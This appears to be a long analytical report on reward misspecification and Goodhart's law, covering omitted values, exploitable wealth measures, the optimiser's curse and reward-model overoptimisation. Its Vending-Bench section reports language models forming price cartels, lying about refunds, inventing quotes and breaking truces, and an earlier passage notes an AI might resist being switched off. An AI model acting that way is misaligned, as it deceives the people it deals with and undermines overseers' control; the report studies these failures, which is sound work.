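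When σ is 1 or below, no amount of other goods can make up for having none of the missing one. The owner loses all the value even if she would have spent only 1% of her budget on it. In the logarithmic portfolio, an agent that gives water a thousandth of its proper share still leaves the owner with more than half the value, but an agent that gives it zero weight leaves her with none. Yudkowsky's argument that a future lacking a single human value could be worthless holds only if that value is nearly this hard to replace.

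The formula assumes that the owner has none of the missing item and that nobody else will supply it. Often both assumptions are false. Suppose an agent with a budget of $100 leaves water out of the logarithmic portfolio, where water should have a 10% share. If the owner already has one unit of water, she loses 13.5% of her total resources instead of everything. With five units, she loses 2.3%. If she can sell some of her other goods to buy $10 of water, at a 2% fee, the omission costs her about 20 cents.

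These escapes work only if the robot leaves the person's water and the market alone. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot can run down whatever she already has. If it can sell her five units of water to buy more gold, it will, so her initial supply doesn't protect her. She also values some things, such as her health, that she can't buy back in any market.

### Omissions in trained agents

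In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used reinforcement learning to train simulated agents on nine faulty rewards. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks and checked whether the true reward fell. Four of the faulty rewards had a wrong weight, and two left out a penalty altogether.

| Task | Fault in the reward | Did the true reward fall? |
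| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic control | Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| Traffic control | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes |
| Covid policy | Weight on health too small | No |
| Atari game | Weight on smooth movement too small | No |
| Covid policy | Political cost missing | Yes |
| Insulin dosing | Cost of treatment missing | Yes |

In the Covid simulation whose objective left out political costs, larger networks imposed restrictions early, before the public could see many people falling ill. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the networks did well on health and the economy. They did badly on the true reward, which included the political cost of imposing rules before people saw a need for them. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much insulin that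 the treatment cost more than the emergency visits it prevented.

The difference between one failure in four and two in two is what one would expect from the formulas, but six cases are too few to settle much. Pan and colleagues didn't make the errors in the weights comparable in size to the missing costs, and they classified the two omissions as a poor choice of what to measure. The Atari result also depends on how they strengthened the agent. When they trained it for longer instead of enlarging its network, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

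### Protecting what is not on the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest forbidding the robot from changing anything its objective doesn't include. If the other items stay fixed and the listed ones are valued correctly, every gain in the robot's score is a real gain. Suppose the owner in the happiness and beauty example starts with three units of each, and the robot must leave beauty at 3. It then raises happiness to 3.58 and her utility to 6.58, the same result as with weights of 1.2 and 0.8. But as Neth points out, items are often left out of an objective because nobody can measure them, and it is hard to hold something constant without measuring it.

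The person could also change the objective as the robot works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process leads to the best possible outcome if she repeatedly gives the robot only the items with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and everything else stays fixed. But she has to know the sensitivity of every item at every stage, and Neth doubts that anyone with so much information would need a proxy.

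Without some limit on the robot's behaviour, even frequent supervision may not help. A robot that destroys a large amount of something its objective leaves out, for a tiny gain in its score, can do harm before its supervisor first checks on it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in this worst case, the best result she can guarantee is no gain, by switching the robot off immediately. Their more hopeful results assume that the robot doesn't waste resources and works slowly compared with the time she needs to react.

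Neth's own suggestion requires less information, because the owner needs to know only whether her true utility is rising or falling. She lets the agent work until that utility starts to fall, switches the agent off, and tries to write a better objective. In the content recommendation example, designers who stopped at the first decline would have 5 of everything and a total of 20, the best possible. Neth warns that the harm may appear late. If the decline in well-being became visible only when revenue and engagement had reached 7 each, the designers would stop with a total of 16, below the 18 they started with. Neth also warns that the harm may have some other cause, and that an AI system may not let anyone switch it off.

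## Can a rough measure of wealth be exploited by the agent that maximises it?

A list can include everything the owner values, with good weights, and still fail if the agent can raise the readings without producing the goods. Tim Tyler's critics in 2008 worried mostly about this and said little about his weights. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, the replies about printed money, oil vouchers, old paintings and gold seem to be from one person, since each continues the last. A later reply about lumber apparently came from someone else.

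### Printed money and empty vouchers

The critic began with dollars, although Tyler had already moved to wealth measured in things like gold or barrels of oil. An agent paid in dollars could get far more of them by taking control of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, than by any kind of trade, because it could then issue as many notes as it liked. If its utility function defines a dollar as something the Federal Reserve issues, the agent needs to preserve only as much of the Federal Reserve as that definition requires.

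Venezuela's inflation shows how little a large amount of money can be worth. Herrera Anchustegui and Soliman Hunter (2019) put it at 500,000% in September 2018. When prices rise by that much, a person whose money grows a thousandfold can buy only a fifth of what she could before.

The critic thought that measuring wealth in barrels of oil had the same weakness, and imagined an oil bank that issues vouchers for far more barrels than it holds, each good for one barrel. Tyler objected that everyone, including the AI, would know the vouchers were worthless. The critic replied that the bank could still exchange any particular voucher for a barrel.

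Both of them could be right. Suppose the bank has a million barrels of oil, oil sells at $70 a barrel, and the agent issues a billion vouchers, each for one barrel. Outsiders hold a few thousand and the bank honours every one they present, so a voucher trades at $70. The agent keeps the rest and records a fortune of about $70 billion, although the oil is worth $70 million. Tyler is right that nobody would pay $70 billion for the vouchers, but the agent doesn't need a buyer if its score is the number of vouchers it holds multiplied by the price of one.

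Venezuela's government also tried something like an oil voucher in February 2018, when it launched the petro, a cryptocurrency whose value it pegged to a barrel of oil. Mises Wire, a free-market economics site, argued that a commodity backs a currency only if holders can convert the currency into it on demand. The oil bank passes that test as long as few holders redeem their vouchers, so a measure of wealth has to count only the oil the bank could deliver if every voucher were redeemed.

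Tyler's fuller answer was that the AI would pursue actual access to resources rather than a higher number on a counter. He quoted the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had predicted that AIs "will try to prevent counterfeit utility". This answer solves the voucher problem under the strict definition of "access". It also removes the AI's reason to keep printing notes, because notes that buy nothing wouldn't increase its access to resources.

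But it doesn't remove the reason to seize the central bank. Suppose prices rise in proportion to the number of notes. An agent that prints as many notes as everyone else holds can then buy half of whatever is for sale, and one that prints nine times as many can buy 90%. Printing more than that would gain the agent little and might lead people to stop accepting the notes, so it would print less than the critic feared. It would still have taken most of the value of other people's savings and used it to buy real goods.

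### Old paintings and felled forests

The critic also pointed out that nobody is making new original Van Goghs, so a definition of wealth could break down if its basket of goods included one. If the agent's score is the number of complete baskets it could own, the score can't exceed the number of surviving paintings, and once it reaches that limit, more oil adds nothing. If the score is the agent's money divided by the price of a basket, it rises whenever the paintings get cheaper. The agent could then gain by flooding the market with forgeries that no expert can tell from the originals. If a fire destroyed the last painting, the basket would have no price, and somebody would have to choose a substitute. The phrase "actual access" doesn't resolve these problems.

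The reply about lumber supposed that the AI measures wealth in physical resources. The commenter wrote that such an AI would cut down all the trees for lumber and turn all the animals into oil, even if technology had advanced beyond needing either. Tyler's answer doesn't protect against this, because the lumber isn't counterfeit and the agent has full access to it.

The agent's objective has two faults here. It omits the living forest, and it measures usefulness by the amount of lumber even after lumber has stopped being useful. Correcting only the second fault might not save the trees, since the agent could still clear the forest for land. The commenter then supposed that somebody found a clever way to value every resource and gave people the products they wanted. One of the products would still cause cancer, because the objective omitted health and the AI had no information that people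 mind getting cancer.

The forest also shows that what counts as a resource depends on the goal. In decision theory, something is a resource if it can serve several goals and spending it on one makes it unavailable for the others. A forest is a resource to a builder, who could use the wood for houses or fuel, but it is part of the final goal for someone who wants the forest to exist. So nobody can complete a list of resources without first deciding what they are for. Tyler's portfolio partly allows for this, since he would set the proportions by "expected needs", but those needs have to be specified separately.

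An agent whose final goal is wealth also has no reason to spend it, except to get more. Its owner presumably wanted the wealth for something, but she has to take the money from the agent before she can use it, which is a loss by the agent's measure.

Tyler had a more hopeful view of money. *The Awakening Marketplace* describes it as a way humans have already developed to represent utility. Another of Omohundro's ideas, reported in the essay *Money*, gives this some support. The idea is that an approximately rational agent should gain nothing by moving a unit of resource from one task to another, because it would already have made any move that helped. Everything worth doing can therefore be measured in a single currency inside the agent. But the agent's own utility function sets the exchange rates, so an agent with a different goal will have different ones. The principle also covers only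 the value of moving one more unit, and market prices have the same limit.

### What the next tonne is worth

A market price is what someone will pay for the next unit. That is all a small owner needs to know, because selling ten ounces of gold hardly moves the price. A large owner also has to consider what Interfluidity, an economics blog, calls price impact, which is how far a price moves against someone who is buying or selling. The critic made this point about the gold in Fort Knox.

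Suppose the world has 1,000 tonnes of an imaginary metal, and the people other than the agent together always hold $1 billion worth of it, however many tonnes they have. A tonne costs $1 million when they have all 1,000 tonnes and $10 million when they have only 100. As the agent buys the metal, the price rises.

| Tonnes bought | Price of the next tonne | Total paid | Holding valued at that price |
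| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | $2 million | $0.69 billion | $1 billion |
| 900 | $10 million | $2.3 billion | $9 billion |
| 990 | $100 million | $4.6 billion | $99 billion |
| 999 | $1 billion | $6.9 billion | $999 billion |

If the agent's score values its holding at the latest price, buying the metal looks very profitable. After buying 990 tonnes, it has spent $4.6 billion and appears to own $99 billion worth. But if it sold the metal back a little at a time, the price would fall along the same path, and it would recover exactly $4.6 billion. If it had to sell everything at once at a single price, it would get $1 million a tonne, or less than $1 billion in total. The world has no more metal than before, and other people have only 1% of what they had.

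A better rule is to value the holding at what all of it would fetch if sold. The agent then gains nothing from the purchases, so it has no reason to make them. But someone has to estimate this value, because nobody can observe it until the agent sells.

Prices can also understate a large loss. Suppose the agent can use up 900 of the 1,000 tonnes to make something worth $1.5 billion. At $1 million a tonne, the metal costs $0.9 billion, so the plan seems to make a profit. But people would give up the uses they value least first, and then uses that matter more and more to them. On the same price curve, the 900 tonnes are worth $2.3 billion to them, so the plan does more harm than good. Likewise, today's price of a log roughly measures the loss from felling one more tree, and an agent that multiplies it by the number of trees in the world will greatly underestimate the loss from felling them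 all.

### Fixed and updated baskets

Economists correct for changing prices by dividing a sum of money by a price index, which compares the cost of a basket of goods now with its cost at some earlier date. The two standard indices bear the names of the nineteenth-century German economists Étienne Laspeyres and Hermann Paasche:

Laspeyres index = cost of the old basket at new prices / cost of the old basket at old prices

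Paasche index = cost of the new basket at new prices / cost of the new basket at old prices

The Laspeyres basket is fixed, and the Paasche basket changes with what people buy. An agent that can move prices may be able to raise its score with either.

Suppose an owner has $100. Gems and energy each cost $1 a unit, and she buys 50 of each. She has no use for more than 50 gems. Her agent builds factories that make gems so cheaply that the price of gems falls to one cent, but the factories use so much energy that the price of energy doubles to $2. The agent then spends her $100 on 2,500 gems and 37.5 units of energy.

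At the old prices these purchases would have cost $2,537.50. The Paasche index is therefore 100/2,537.50, or about 0.04, and dividing her $100 by it gives a measured wealth of $2,537.50. By this measure she is 25 times as rich as before, but she has a quarter less energy and 2,450 gems that she can't use. She would have lost some energy even if she had shopped more sensibly, because after paying 50 cents for 50 gems she could have afforded only 49.75 units.

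The fixed basket works better here. Fifty gems and 50 units of energy now cost $100.50, so the Laspeyres index is 1.005 and her measured wealth falls slightly, to $99.50. If she chose the old basket herself and can buy at the recorded prices, a measured wealth above $100 guarantees that she can afford that basket and have money left over.

An agent can raise the score without making its owner better off only by breaking one of those conditions. It could leave the real price of gems at $1 and sell a few to an accomplice for one cent each. If the index uses the latest recorded sale, and energy still costs $1, the old basket appears to cost $50.50 and the owner's wealth appears to be $198, even though nobody will sell her 50 gems at one cent each. Or the agent could wait until she no longer wants gems and then lower their real price to one cent for everyone. The score would again be $198, but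 she would have gained nothing.

The fake sale would work with almost any proportions of gems and energy in the basket, so refining the weights would not prevent it. It is possible because the agent can influence the prices used to calculate its own score. A trader too small to influence those prices could safely use a crude basket.

### AI agents that run a vending machine

Researchers can now observe how AI models behave when they run simulated businesses for a score in money. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of a simulated vending machine to test whether they could stay coherent over a long task. Each step was very simple, but the models often got worse as the run went on. Backlund and Petersson noted that people could use the ability to acquire capital and manage resources for harm as well as good.

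Andon Labs, the San Francisco company that Petersson leads, followed this with Vending-Bench 2. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model runs a business for a simulated year. The model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial, and its score is averaged over five runs. Each model starts with $500, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, and only the final bank balance counts. In a competitive version called Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

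The balances have risen quickly. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives an average of $8,018 for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, against the previous record of $5,478 from Google's Gemini 3. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had averaged $11,182. The models earned less when they had to compete. TechFeed reports that in a July round of Arena, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives the $11,182 as a result of the competition, but it seems to belong to the solo test.)

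Some of the methods were dishonest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the Anthropic models Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds, and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. According to Futurism, Opus 4.6 also sent its rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied it, and the cartel it organised raised the price of bottled water to $3.

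Later models did similar things. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper quote that did not exist, and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock. In a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, it was the only model to start price collusion. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

The details about Opus 5 come from press accounts of Andon Labs' findings. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model made up competitors' quotes and broke 11 truces over prices, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs.

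In a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and the other models were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. This reduced its profit per bottle from 65 cents to 64 and made its machine the cheapest on the street.

These were mostly omissions from the score. A lie to a supplier adds to the balance and subtracts nothing, because the score has no entry for honesty, the law or the customers' interests. The refunds may also involve a measurement error, if the balance is supposed to show how well the business is doing. A year-end balance includes the money a model has kept from its customers, but not the sales it would lose the following year when they stayed away. None of this was a weighting error, because a score with only one item has no ratios to get wrong. Nor was it counterfeiting,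 since the money was really in the simulated account, as Tyler's "actual access" requires.

Adding the missing items would take some thought, because a reward for keeping promises, for example, would have given Sol a reason to stay at $2.15, and the customers would have paid the cartel's price. The same problem probably affects other tests, since *AutoVend* (2026) lists several more simulated shops whose designers judge an agent mainly by its accumulated economic outcome.

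But the score isn't the only influence on a model's behaviour. Opus 4.8 had the same incentive as its predecessors, but Andon Labs saw only one of their bad habits in it, price-fixing, and saw that less often. Presumably its training had supplied some of what the score leaves out. Opus 4.8 also made less money than Opus 4.7, which Andon Labs attributed to memory problems rather than better behaviour. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens (the units of text in which a model works through a problem), so it had to compress its record of past events more than twice as often and probably forgot more. At a lower setting it did much better, though still not as well as Opus 4.7.

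## Do small errors cost more as the optimiser gets stronger?

The vending-machine models raised their balances partly by methods that the score should not have rewarded. A search can also go wrong when no agent games the score. Suppose an agent compares many options using a score with small random errors. The top-scoring option will probably be good, but like the overrated stocks in an optimised portfolio, it will probably rank first partly because an error raised its score. A stronger agent can compare more options, so it will encounter larger errors of this kind.

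### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In its simplest example, an analyst compares three projects that are all truly worth zero. Her estimates are right on average, and their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. She picks the project with the highest estimate, which is 0.85 too high on average. This average overestimate rises to 1.5 with ten such projects and 3.2 with 1,000.

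The disappointment shrinks when the projects really differ:

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. A mistake in their original simulation had understated the curse. At a gap of 1, for example, they had first reported 0.22.

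Disappointment differs from regret. When all three projects are worth zero, the analyst's disappointment is largest, but her regret is zero because she couldn't have chosen better.

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The analyst moves each estimate part of the way towards what she expected before the analysis, and moves less reliable estimates further. Suppose she expects projects to be worth about 0, give or take 1. Project A has an estimate of 4 with a typical error of 2, and project B has an estimate of 3 with a typical error of 0.5. She multiplies A's estimate by 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2 and B's by 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8. The results are 0.8 and 2.4, so she should choose B.

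If all the estimates are equally reliable, the adjustment shrinks them by the same factor. The analyst is no longer disappointed, but she chooses the same project as before, with the same regret. She also has to know how much projects vary, which a hierarchical Bayesian analysis estimates from the projects themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, reports that Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis in a paper, and that the post's author did so in another, a year apart.

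### More search brings more value and more regret

In most searches the options do differ, and the score is partly right. Suppose the true values and the errors both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and are unrelated to each other. These are the average results:

| Options compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value available | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
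| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 | 1.42 |

Half of the winning option's score is error, because errors vary as much as true values do. Regret, the gap between the best available value and the winner's true value, more than triples when the number of options rises from ten to a million. The winner's true value grows by the same factor, so the owner gets 71% of the best available value in both cases.

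If the standard deviation of the errors is ε times that of the true values, she keeps a fraction 1/√(1 + ε²) of the best value, however many options the agent compares. For ε = 0.1, she loses about 0.5%. Halving ε cuts the loss to about a quarter, as it did for small weighting errors on a smooth peak.

The same arithmetic covers wrong weights. Suppose every option contains some gold, energy, land and water, and the four amounts vary independently on bell curves of the same width. Measured from the average option, the owner then keeps this share of the best value:

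(w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) / (√(w₁² + … + wₙ²) × √(v₁² + … + vₙ²))

Her true weights were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. An agent that uses 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1 loses her 2.1%, whether it compares ten options or a million. An agent that uses equal weights loses her 8.7%. One that leaves out water loses her only 1.7%, although earlier omissions were disastrous, because it picks among ready-made options and can't convert water into gold. The water in its choice therefore stays near the average instead of falling to the minimum.

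People often discuss this subject in terms of Goodhart's law, which in its popular form states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) combines the law with the optimiser's curse into "Goodhart's curse", the claim that optimising for a measure implicitly maximises its divergence from the target. This claim is too strong for normally distributed errors, since the divergence grows only in step with the true value.

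Rising regret also doesn't necessarily mean harm. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object to theories that judge an agent only against the best it could have done, because an agent can do worse than that and still be useful. They instead compare the agent's results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below that baseline, but they reserve "catastrophic" for agents that undo much of what makes the present better than a world unrelated to human preferences. By their standard, every winner in the table improves on a typical option.

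### When one huge error wins

Normally distributed errors are almost never huge. An error above 3 standard deviations occurs about once in 740 draws, and one above 6 about once in a billion. Some other errors have heavier tails, meaning that very large ones are much less rare. In the example below, calculated for this report, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The error is always at least 0.01, and the chance that it exceeds a larger number x is (0.01/x)³, so it exceeds 0.1 once in a thousand draws and exceeds 1 once in a million. The correlation between score and true value is above 0.999, which almost anyone would consider excellent.

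| Options selected | Average true value | Average with an exact score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1 in 10 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Top 1 in 100 | 0.991 | 0.995 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.979 | 0.9995 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Selecting the top 1% works almost perfectly, but selecting the top one in a billion gives an average true value hardly better than the 0.5 expected from picking at random. To reach a score of 10, an option with a true value of 1 needs an error of 9, and an option with a true value of 0 needs an error of 10. This difference is small, so a high true value hardly improves an option's chances of being selected. If the lowest selected score is 1 + a, the average true value of the selected options is (1 + a)/(1 + 2a) for a above 0.01, which falls towards 0.5 as a grows.

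If values and errors are both normally distributed, however, a high score most likely comes from a high value and a large error together. The probability of a draw near x falls as e^(−x²/2), so the probability of scoring 10 with an error of 10 and a value of 0 is proportional to e^(−50), while with an error and a value of 5 each it is proportional to e^(−25). The second is far more likely, so options that win with high scores also have high true values.

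El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed several combinations of value and error. When values have an upper limit and errors follow a power law, as in the table, the true value first rises as selection gets stronger, then falls back to the average of the unselected options. They warn that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and true value, can be counterproductive. This limit is about the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

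The rule is somewhat cautious, giving 3% for the example above, where the true value peaks at about the top 1%. It also applies only to heavy tails. For normal errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the score stays informative among the top options down to a fraction of roughly e^(−1/(2ε²)). With a correlation of 0.99, that is one option in 50 billion, compared with 14% for the power law. So the correlation between a proxy and the true objective, the usual check, gives little idea of how hard an agent can safely optimise.

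Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two similar results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Both assume that the errors are unrelated to the true values. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, the average true value of the selected options returns to the overall average as the required score rises. This is the "catastrophic" case, but it leaves people no worse off than before they optimised. If the errors have a light enough tail and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options grows without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that a power-law error becomes harmless when the true values have the heavier tail, because a very high score then usually comes from a very high true value.

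That last point matters for weights. If a few options contain vast amounts of gold and the agent overweights gold by 25%, it scores those options far too high, but their true value is also vast. As long as all the amounts are positive, the earlier guarantee still holds and the owner keeps at least 60% of the best value. A small positive weight on something worthless is more dangerous. It has little effect on ordinary options, but if the worthless thing has a heavy tail and the valuable ones don't, a strong enough search will select for the worthless thing alone.

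### Errors that favour bad options

So far the errors have had nothing to do with an option's quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. Let a be the variance of the true values, b the variance of the errors, and c the covariance between them, which is negative if errors tend to favour bad options. For normal distributions, the true value's share of a very high score is

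(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the share is one half, as in the earlier table. Majka and El-Mhamdi state the result for errors that vary less than true values, in which case the share is always positive because c can't be lower than −√(ab). If the errors vary more, the share can be negative. For example, an essay grader might be impressed by confidence when the worst essays are the most confident. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, quality falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. This loss comes from the negative covariance c, since errors of the same size with no covariance would give a share of one fifth.

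They sort the possible outcomes into four kinds:

| Kind of Goodhart effect | What happens to the true value as the score rises | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Rises to its maximum, and the score stays informative | Heavy-tailed values, light-tailed errors |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, but the score stops telling the top options apart | Normal values and errors |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed values, heavy-tailed independent errors |
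| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed errors that are largest for the worst options |

(The 2024 paper used "strong" more loosely, for any case in which higher scores go with lower true values among the top options.)

In the strong case, the average true value of the options the agent selects can fall without limit as it selects more strictly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example of this in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, so most checks would miss the problem. The fall happens because the errors have a heavier tail for worse options.

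Heavy tails aren't necessary for trouble. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for any option worth more than 1 or less than −1, and has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for the mediocre options in between. The errors again average zero at every level of true value. A mediocre option with a lucky error is nevertheless much more likely to score 10 than an option truly worth 10, so a strong search will choose mediocre ones. (Kwa and colleagues give the true value in the limit as 0. It should be close to 1, since the best of the mediocre options need the least luck, but either way the search never gets to the excellent options.)

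El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever she has already seen. The designers test candidate systems on a model of her that has one error: it gives her underlying taste the weight of 50 past items instead of 5. Across 100,000 candidates, the correlation between measured and true satisfaction was 0.8. The candidate with the highest measured satisfaction had a true score of 986, while the highest true score among the candidates was 56,539.

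The 98% loss is due in large part to the very sharp peak in the satisfaction score. A perfectly matched item earns 100,000 points, while one that misses by 0.1 earns just under 100. A tenfold error also isn't small. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

### A low average error is not enough

Suppose a learned score is exact except for one kind of answer, which it scores 1,000 points too high and which comes up once in a million answers. The average error is only 0.001, and a test on 10,000 answers would miss the fault 99% of the time. But an agent that maximises the score will produce only this kind of answer if it can. The earlier limit of 2ε on regret doesn't help, because ε is the largest error on any reachable option, which is 1,000 here.

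In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2025) proved that a sufficiently low average error on a given distribution of test data guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of average error, there are realistic distributions on which a reward function can stay within that level and still lead to a policy with high regret.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a wrong reward eventually lowers the true reward in small planning problems, such as crossing a grid or avoiding a cliff. For each problem, they made ten proxies by blending the true reward with a separately drawn one in different proportions, then optimised each proxy increasingly strongly. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell.

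Their explanation uses the weighted sum again. A policy takes each action in each situation with a certain frequency, and its total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action. A reward function is therefore a list of weights. The frequencies that an agent can achieve form a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. As the agent moves through the solid to increase the proxy reward, it will generally gain true reward too, if the two lists of weights point in roughly similar directions. Once it reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, which can take it away from the point with the highest true reward.

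The 19.3% figure covers proxies that range from nearly right to unrelated, so it is a poor estimate of the effect of small errors. In the simplest problem Karwowski and colleagues drew, the agent ended up at a different corner only when the angle between the two lists of weights passed a critical size. A smaller error did no harm, as when the agent misjudged energy a little and still chose the right bundle. They also derive a rule for stopping the optimisation early and prove that it avoids the fall.

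### Language models and learned rewards

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a reward model to score answers, using people's choices between pairs of answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model always has some error, so developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point. They measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, K, which also gave the loss from wrong portfolio weights.

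The classic experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring what people really think of millions of answers would have been too expensive, so they let one "gold-standard" reward model play the part of the human. It labelled the data on which they trained other reward models, and they optimised answers against these. The gold score first rose and then fell, which they call overoptimisation. With d for the square root of K, two formulas fitted the curves well:

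- best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score: gold gain = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β ln d)

The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero shows that, under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). It falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. For best-of-n sampling, K is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so if the gain peaked at n = 100, it would vanish only at about n = 5 million. Under the second formula, the gain vanishes at about 7.4 times the divergence at which it peaks. The decline was less pronounced with larger reward models and more data.

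Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges the answers. Correcting for the length of answers didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length, a kind of error that consistently favours certain answers.

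Kwa and colleagues prove that a penalty on K does not always protect against heavy-tailed errors. For example, the chance that a score exceeds t might be 1/t³. A model could then double its average score, from 1.5 to 3, by giving an answer that scores above a million once in a million answers and otherwise behaving as before. This would produce a divergence of only about 0.00003. With normally distributed scores whose standard deviation is 1, raising the average by the same 1.5 would need a divergence of at least 1.1. The penalty in the heavy-tailed case is therefore tiny, even though the rare answers are enormously overrated and the rest are no better than before.

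They then checked whether real reward models have such tails, using two open models to score 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings from a chat model. The scores mostly looked roughly normally distributed, with one ambiguous case among the random strings. They also searched for overrated text and found little worth exploiting. A model that used the best string 1% of the time would have raised its average score by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13.

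Light-tailed errors that are unrelated to quality shouldn't make the true score fall, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are most likely related to quality, so that the answers a reward model overrates most are ones people dislike. They also allow that errors in the 2022 reward models may have had heavier tails than those in the open models, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too.

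Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, conclude that the true gain is roughly proportional to the smaller of √K and √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Similarly, the best of n draws from a bell curve grows like √(2 ln n). The comparisons give the reward model limited information about which answers are good, so pushing K beyond about ln M adds no true gain and risks overoptimisation. On this theory, more data raises the peak slowly, since doubling the highest possible gain would mean raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

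They tested this with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The gold standard was again a model rather than a person, and it had 70 billion parameters. When the labels were exact, the predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak. But for the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well (99.0% against 99.2%), so the square root is less certain than the slow growth.

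Overoptimisation remains a problem in 2026, and the usual remedy is still to limit how far training can go. Marklund and colleagues give this remedy a theoretical basis, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any amount of information about what people want, however small, some proxy containing only that much gives a better result than no optimisation if it is optimised gently enough and the starting policies meet a mild condition. The theorem guarantees that a good stopping point exists but doesn't locate it, and the same agent under full optimisation could still end in catastrophe.

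### Random errors and repeated ones

Errors of the same size can have very different effects depending on whether they repeat. In the earlier search among 1,000 options, where values and errors are normally distributed and the best option is worth 3.24, the agent could score every option several times and use the average. The errors partly cancel if they are fresh each time, but if an option gets the same error every time, its average score is no better than a single score.

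| Times each option is scored | Winner's true value, fresh errors | Winner's true value, repeated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 2.90 | 2.29 |
| 16 | 3.14 | 2.29 |
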